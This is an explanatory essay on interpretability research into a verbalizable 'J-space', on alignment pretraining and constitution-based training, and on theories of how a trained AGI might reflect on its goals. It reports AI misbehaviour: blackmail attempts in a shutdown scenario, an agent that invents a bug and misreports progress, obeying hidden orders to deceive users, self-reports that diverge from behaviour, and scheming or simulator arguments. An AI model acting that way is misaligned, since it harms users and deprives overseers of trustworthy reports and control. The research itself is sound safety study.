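A report might be grounded in one part of a model's activity while the rest remains out of reach. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part that a model can put into words. They measured how a small change in the activity h at layer ℓ and position t in the text affects the final layer at the same and later positions:

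J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over positions t and t′ ≥ t in 1,000 texts.

The Jacobian lens, a method from Gurnee and colleagues, multiplies a layer's activity by the matrix J_ℓ to estimate its average effect on the final layer, from which the model calculates a score for each word. The lens produces a ranked list of words that the activity tends to make the model write, now or later. It uses an average because a pattern may promote the word "spider" in one sentence for reasons that do not apply elsewhere.

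The J-space is the activity that a small number of these word patterns, usually no more than 25, can reproduce. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activity. In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "soccer" ranked high in the lens. When they replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model named rugby.

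Some link between the lens and the model's reports is built in, because the method selects patterns that affect later words. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether other activity could drive reports equally well. They split their concept vectors into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and scaled both to the same strength. Swapping the inside part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. The inside part normally made up only 6 or 7% of a concept vector's variance.

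A model's reports can therefore differ from what drives its behaviour. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked to name the language, it answered French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In their *External commentary* (2026) on the study, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache cite earlier work in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with its actual method. They compare this to the explanations people invent for their own choices.

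Models can also represent something about themselves without reporting it. Gurnee and colleagues started a model's answer with an option that it had rejected when asked for its preferences. The word "BUT" then became prominent in the J-space. In 88% of cases, the model still went on to argue for that option.

According to Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the J-space developed in training rather than by design, and it already exists in the base model. Post-training seems to add the assistant's own perspective. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told models not to think about a concept while copying a sentence, and the concept usually appeared in the J-space anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials with the post-trained model and 17% with the base model. They did not appear when models were told to think about the concept.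 Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as self-monitoring, but only tentatively, because the words might be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure.

### Recognising one's own situation

Post-training also affects how a model represents the role it is playing. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to play 40 characters, including a demon and a poet. The words "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high in its J-space at the start of its turn. They did not rank high when it answered as Claude, and they never did in the base model on the same conversations. "Disclaimer" appeared in none of the conversations, so the model was not just repeating what it had read.

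A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Gurnee and colleagues examined this in a well-known scenario in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Sonnet 4.5's J-space contained "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before the model had written anything.

They then removed the patterns for about 30 words and word fragments such as "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and "testing", and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

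| Result | Normal model | Patterns removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The difference in blackmail is unlikely to be due to chance, although the runs came from only six prompts. Recognising the test therefore seems to have prevented some bad behaviour. The altered model still declined to blackmail anyone in 93% of runs, usually on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was not the only cause of good behaviour. The removed patterns may also have other uses, so removing them could have affected more than the model's recognition of tests.

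In a case involving another kind of deception, an automated tester gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results about Anthropic. While the model read them, its J-space contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model ignored the results in its answer but did not mention its suspicion. These cases show that recognising a situation affects what a model does, but they do not identify which stage of training produced this ability.

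### Text about AI in the pretraining data

A base model learns about AI systems largely from what people have written about them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects how a model behaves when a prompt describes it as an AI assistant. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first was trained on ordinary web data, and the second on the same data with most discussion of AI removed. For the third, they added synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and for the fourth, documents in which the systems behaved well. The added text made up about 1% of the training data.

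Each test question described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned choice. In one, an AI system can design its successor to serve either its developers' goals or its own. The table shows how often the base models picked the misaligned choice. The researchers generated synthetic documents about situations like those in the questions based on articles, but none for the questions based on textbooks.

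| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The positive documents had a large benefit, which extended to questions for which the models had seen no matching documents. The evidence that negative text causes harm is weaker. A model guessing between two choices would pick the misaligned one half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to guessing. The negative documents also had no effect on the textbook questions. Filtering reduced misaligned choices, but it removed over 9% of the pretraining data, including neutral discussion of AI, so the reduction may not be due to the loss of negative depictions.

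Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. On the article questions, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with the positive documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, while the model trained on ordinary web data chose it 34% of the time. The model trained with the negative documents now also did better than the one trained on ordinary web data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training, although they also found that some ways of adding negative text had lasting bad effects.

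Adding the positive documents only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit, so developers could apply the method to a model they have already pretrained. The method lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by at most 4 percentage points.

Tice and colleagues call the resulting tendencies an "alignment prior", which is learned and which developers can shift by choosing training documents. But a multiple-choice answer shows only which option the model predicts an AI assistant would choose. A model could learn to predict this and still act differently in a long task, where the options are not written out.

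### Training with a written constitution

Developers can also write down the character they want. Anthropic has done this in a constitution, a document that sets out principles for Claude. Gurnee and colleagues used it to test whether training a model to reflect on its conduct in a certain way would also change the conduct itself. They proceeded as follows:

1. They let Claude Haiku 4.5 work on 10,000 tasks and stopped it partway through each one.
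2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They gave the model 20 principles from the constitution and had it write a reflection that applied the relevant ones to the task.
4. They deleted the principles from the examples and trained the model to produce the reflection without them.

The training changed only what the model would write if someone interrupted it with such a question, and nobody did so in the tests. In one test, the model was placed in 27 long tasks in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one, then asked for a progress report. The average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In the other test, the instructions for 100 professional roles contained a hidden order to deceive the user. The average deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, mostly because the model more often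 refused the order and told the user about it.

After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" were more active in the J-space. Removing the patterns for words like these raised the trained model's dishonesty score from 0.07 to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25, so most of the improvement depended on them. In the deception test, the same kind of removal raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 and the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48. The gap between them shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the improvement on this test must have another cause.

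These results are evidence that written principles can affect behaviour through what a model is disposed to write about itself. They cover one model and two tests of honesty, both scored by another language model. Anthropic chose the principles and the questions but did not specify how the model would represent them. The researchers had to examine the trained network to find out.

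## How far can the self-reflection of a trained AGI be predicted?

A trained AGI is a system with general ability at or above the human level, produced mainly by training rather than written by hand. Such a system might examine and then revise its own reasoning and goals, and its designers would want to know beforehand what it would conclude. If they could specify its prior and its goal, they could in principle derive the answer, though this derivation partly fails even for an ideal reasoner. For a trained system, they have to infer the answer from what they know about training, which requires several uncertain premises.

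### An ideal reasoner outside its world

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, has a fully specified prior and goal. Its prior is the Solomonoff prior over programs that might be generating its environment, and its goal is to maximise its total reward. At each step, it considers every program that fits its history and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

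Suppose two programs fit AIXI's history, and AIXI can press a button or leave it alone. In the 10-bit program, pressing earns 1 point. In the 12-bit program, pressing loses 10. Leaving the button alone earns nothing in either. The shorter program is four times as probable, so the expected reward for pressing is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, and AIXI leaves the button alone. Anyone who knows the prior, the goal and the history can derive this choice.

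Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that AIXI considers only computable environments but is not computable itself, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. It stands outside its environment, like someone playing a video game. A real system is embedded, meaning it runs on hardware inside the world, is smaller than the world and consists of parts that can change.

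AIXI can predict almost as well as any computable predictor even if none of its hypotheses is true. But its beliefs may then oscillate forever, and it may get causes wrong. The known results about how well AIXI acts, rather than predicts, assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses.

A reasoner that is part of its world faces problems of self-reference. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a mapmaker who has to draw the final route of a road while the builders, who can see the map, deliberately build something else, so no map can be right. A known remedy is the reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1, then does the opposite. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers at random, the program outputs 1 half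 the time and the contradiction disappears. Agents with such an oracle can model themselves and each other as ordinary parts of the world, but like AIXI, they need unlimited computing power.

Self-knowledge can also lead to bad decisions. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take $5 or $10. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", with x greater than y. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

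1. If P has a proof, the agent will find it and take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent does not take the $10.
3. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, one can prove P.

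With enough time to search, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. A designer who knew the agent's code could derive this result, but would be unlikely to expect it from an agent whose goal is to get money.

Real agents also have limited time to think. Demski and Garrabrant note that no computable set of probabilities can be consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich logical theory. An agent's conclusions about itself may therefore depend on which consequences it has worked out so far. Its goal can also lose its meaning when its picture of the world changes, which they call an ontological crisis. For example, an instruction to protect solid objects becomes unclear once the agent models the world as particles. Specifying a prior and a goal would therefore not settle how the agent approximates its own reasoning or how it translates its goal into new concepts.

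### Three premises about a trained system

Nobody writes down the prior of a trained AGI. Its learned prior is itself a product of training. The prediction that it will examine itself as a reasoner guided by simplicity needs three premises:

- Training favours simple solutions.
- The simplicity in question is the relevant kind, a preference for short explanations, and the finished system has this preference too.
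- The system applies the preference to its own reasoning and goals.

The claim that training favours simplicity has the most support, at least for small networks of standard designs. But a different activation function or optimiser can weaken this bias, and there is much less evidence for it in large language models.

It is less clear that this is the relevant kind of simplicity. Ordinary networks struggle to learn parity even though a short program can compute it, and a trained network may not have the same simplicity bias as the process that trained it. The best evidence for such a bias in a trained network is that GPT-3 favors number sequences with short formulas, but that is very different from favoring short explanations of one's own motives.

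There is hardly any direct evidence that a system would apply a preference for simplicity to its own goals. People don't do so consistently. Richard Ngo observes in *Value systematization* that they often try to bring their moral views under general principles but rarely feel the urge to do this with their taste in food. A system also has to represent its goals before it can simplify them, and the experiments with injected concepts suggest that current models have only patchy access to their internal states.

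The prediction depends on all three premises, so it is less certain than any of them. Someone who gave them probabilities of 90%, 60% and 40%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, would give the prediction about 22%.

### The malign-prior argument

Paul Christiano's 2016 argument about the Solomonoff prior illustrates how much depends on these premises. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) develops the argument in more detail. The prior would be "malign" if agents with their own goals could control its predictions.

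Suppose people use a Solomonoff predictor to guess what a camera will record next, and an important decision depends on the guess. The argument goes as follows:

1. The predictor considers every program that reproduces the camera's past data, however long the program takes to run.
2. One of these programs simulates our universe and reads off the camera's data. It has to specify the laws of physics and where to find the camera.
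3. Another program simulates a different universe with simple laws, in which intelligent beings evolve. They realise that a short program describes their universe, so events there influence anyone who uses the Solomonoff prior.
4. The beings simulate worlds where someone is using the prior to make an important decision. They record the data from these simulations in a part of their universe that is easy to specify.
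5. Their data match the camera's until the decision. They then change the data to bring about the outcome they want.

In the passage quoted in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano told the story from the beings' side. Their civilisation explores its universe for a very long time and discovers that its entire physics might fit into a 22-state Turing machine, a simple abstract computer.

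Whether the simulators win depends on which program is shorter. Suppose specifying our laws of physics takes 1,000 bits and locating the camera takes 300, for a total of 1,300. The simulators' program needs 1,100 bits for its laws, 50 to say where the beings record their data and 120 to pick out this simulation from the others, for a total of 1,270. The predictor then favours the simulators by about a billion to one, but small changes to these invented numbers would reverse the result.

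Xu's estimates are rough. He guesses that a suitable universe, including its starting state and the place to read the data, might take about 16 bytes to specify. He bases this on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by simple rules. The beings could also concentrate on users whose version of the prior favours them, perhaps one in a million to one in a billion, and on the one decision in a thousand that matters. Together, these restrictions would be worth about 30 to 40 bits.

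One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then starts to cheat must be longer than one that only predicts correctly. Xu replies that the program specifies only the laws of a universe, and that the beings in it decide to cheat for their own reasons, so the program contains no instruction to cheat.

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, explains why an ideal predictor might fall for this when a person would not. People know that anything that makes predictions about our universe is a physical thing within it, such as a brain or a computer. The Solomonoff prior doesn't assume this. Under that prior, the data could just as well come from inside a star, so a hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that they come from a robot's camera. A hypothesis involving simulators who care only about decision-makers needs fewer extra bits, because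 it already explains part of this. The weakness that keeps AIXI from finding itself in its world therefore also makes it give more weight to the hypothesis that someone is simulating it.

Wyeth still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. The simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have plenty of spare computing power. Its inhabitants would have to care about influencing other universes, and they would lose credibility each time they let an important moment pass without interfering.

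The Solomonoff predictor's guarantee also limits how often the simulators could mislead it. If the true program is 1,300 bits long, the predictor's total extra loss is at most 1,300 bits. But giving the truth a probability of only one in a thousand adds about 10 bits of loss, so the guarantee allows about 130 errors of this size, and the simulators might need only one, at the right moment.

### Would a trained network reason this way?

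Evan Hubinger argued that a preference for simple algorithms could favour schemers, but he has also written that nearly all his hope about the biases of neural networks comes from their not resembling a true simplicity prior. The malign-prior argument shows why this difference could be reassuring. The Solomonoff prior does not penalise running time, so it can favour a program that simulates a whole universe to predict what one camera records. A network performs a limited number of steps for each output, so it could not run such a simulation. Someone who disagreed with Hubinger about the danger replied that they had never meant the Solomonoff prior when they said networks favour simplicity, and would be shocked if the bias had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

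Limiting the running time may not remove the problem entirely. Xu reports Hubinger's own argument that even a fast program could be malign, because it might run a search that finds another program with goals of its own. A commenter on Wyeth's essay suggested a version of Solomonoff's method that limits length and running time and keeps similar guarantees. Another replied that our universe takes far too much computation to simulate within such a limit. The method would have to use another program that predicts well, perhaps one that learns for itself, and the guarantees would not ensure that this program had no goals.

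A review published with Xu's essay argues that the simulators threaten more than the Solomonoff prior. It gives three conditions for the problem to arise: the system prefers simple explanations, its hypotheses are directly about its own observations, and it is intelligent enough to work out what simulators might want. The system does not have to simulate them, just as people can discuss the simulation argument without simulating anything. Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also holds that the argument does not really depend on Solomonoff induction.

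If that is right, we need to ask how a trained AGI would explain its own observations. A model trained on human text has read about AI companies, data centres and safety tests, so the most obvious explanation of its inputs is that a company is running it. It may also suspect that its testers have made the inputs up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly represented the blackmail scenario as fake, and it could have drawn on ordinary knowledge of such tests. The learned prior may therefore protect a system from the more exotic argument, although the training text also includes discussions of simulated worlds.

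A system that found the argument convincing might not act on it either. A commenter on Xu's essay was confident that no abstract argument about simulators would persuade him to stab his family, because vivid, concrete motives usually outweigh abstract ones. The reviewer replied that people have done terrible things because they believed a god would reward or punish them. Both points are about human motives, and training might give a system very different ones.

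Networks can also generalise badly for reasons unrelated to simulators. Christiano argues in *Better priors as a safety problem* that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes the network generalise in ways people would not endorse. Hubinger's reassurance therefore applies only to the failure involving simulators, and gives no reason to expect that a network will understand itself correctly.

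### Towards simpler and more general values

A system's beliefs about its situation do not determine what it will want after thinking about its goals. Ngo expects that AGIs might come to represent their earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, a process he calls value systematization. He compares this to the way Newtonian mechanics became a special case of relativity. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with the single aim of maximising welfare.

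According to Ngo, a preference for simplicity competes with conservatism, the tendency to keep existing values. Suppose a system has ten values that each take 100 bits to describe, and one broader value of 150 bits covers eight of them. Replacing those eight with the broader value and keeping the other two as exceptions reduces the total from 1,000 bits to 350. Dropping the exceptions would save another 200 bits, but the system would lose two things it cares about. Ngo thinks such leftover values are at particular risk of being dropped because they have become disproportionately complex.

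Training could push a system toward broader values through its ordinary simplicity bias, or because developers reward systems for intentions that they can state and justify quickly. The system might also work out broader values itself, and further training might then build its conclusions into the weights. Conservatism, the tendency to keep existing values, can come from gradient descent, which changes a network only gradually, and from developers, who may prefer systems whose values don't shift suddenly.

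Self-reflection could lead a system to good or bad goals. A system that values obedience and human morality might end up wanting to do what people would have wanted under ideal conditions, while one that values emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might end up wanting influence over them. Ngo doubts the extreme case, in which a system comes to want only some tiny molecular pattern, because its earlier self would find that goal alien and because a system with concepts at many levels of abstraction could represent "power" or even "human flourishing" about as simply as the pattern. He also thinks AGIs may systematise their values much less than people do, because large networks have more room for complicated values.

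Ngo also describes the opposite process, value concretization, in which values become narrower. For example, a system that wants resources may end up wanting only money if it is trained further in a setting where money is the only resource. Almost any change in a system's values could seem to fit one process or the other, so a test would have to settle beforehand which one to expect. If systematization occurs, the longer a system reflects, the fewer principles should account for its choices, and it should give up some earlier judgments to fit them. Evidence against systematization would include capable systems that reflected at length but kept a patchwork of separate values, or that simplified their beliefs but not their goals.

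*Complexity of value* suggests that good reasoning might come down to preferring simple hypotheses that match the evidence, while good values consist of many independent parts. Training on some problems could therefore produce reasoning that also works on very different problems, but values that do not. For example, a system might correctly simplify its account of physics but lose something people care about when it simplifies its values.

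### Towards whatever training happened to leave

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic about prediction in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Robin Hanson (2025) paraphrases their argument in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, knowing what process shaped a mind is little help in predicting what it will want in new conditions. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but few observers could have foreseen ice cream, artificial sweeteners or contraception. Similarly, the goals an AI pursues once it is far more powerful may have little to do with the behaviour its developers rewarded.

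Yudkowsky argues that a process of small improvements keeps whatever works, in the order it finds it. The outcome may then depend on details nobody chose. Reflection would not bring the system back to its designers' intentions, because the system would judge its goals by standards that came from the same process.

This position holds that the outcome is hard to foresee and that it would differ if training were repeated with small changes. Evolution is poor evidence for the second claim because nobody can rerun it under the same conditions, but developers can rerun training, at least for smaller systems. If runs that differ only in their random seed all produce the same strange goal, developers could discover it by studying one of them, even if no theory predicted it. The evidence is mixed, since seeds mattered a great deal in the grokking experiments but apparently little for a digit classifier.

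If the position is right, systems with the same training data and objective will want different things after long reflection, and what they want will look odd in light of their training. Evidence against the position would be repeated training runs that kept producing systems with the goals their developers intended, including in situations very unlike training. Agreement among weak systems would be much weaker evidence, because the argument concerns what happens when a system gains many new options.

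### Towards the self-conception that training cultivated

A third possibility is that reflection leads a system back to the kind of agent it learned to be in training. *Morality seems like the domain where humans have the strongest instinct*, a comment on Ngo's essay, suggests that the human urge to systematise values may be cultural. On this account, people learned from science to look for general principles and then applied that habit to morality. If so, a preference for simplicity does not by itself determine how a mind reflects, because the mind also learns what counts as a good reason to change.

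An AI system could get this teaching from documents about how AIs behave or from a written constitution. The experiments with added documents and with reflections based on Anthropic's constitution show that such training can change a model's choices, even in situations the training did not cover. A designer might also use it to strengthen what Ngo calls conservatism, for example by teaching a system to distrust arguments for giving up its commitments.

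These experiments used multiple-choice questions and fairly short tasks, and none of the models had the chance to reconsider its values at length. A system might also describe itself in the terms it learned while something else drives its behaviour, as in the experiment with the Spanish passage. If the position is right, systems trained on different accounts of themselves will endorse different values after long reflection, and will act on those values. It would be wrong if such systems converged on the same values, or if their self-descriptions stopped predicting their behaviour once misbehaving became worthwhile.

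Researchers could compare all three positions in one experiment. They would train several systems with each of several constitutions, changing only the random seed within each group, and let all the systems reflect on their goals for a long time. Values that varied mainly with the constitution would favour a cultivated self-conception, large differences between seeds would favour Yudkowsky and Soares, and a common drift towards fewer and broader values would favour Ngo. The researchers could not rely only on the systems' own statements to measure their values, and they could run the experiment only on systems that are safe to train many times.
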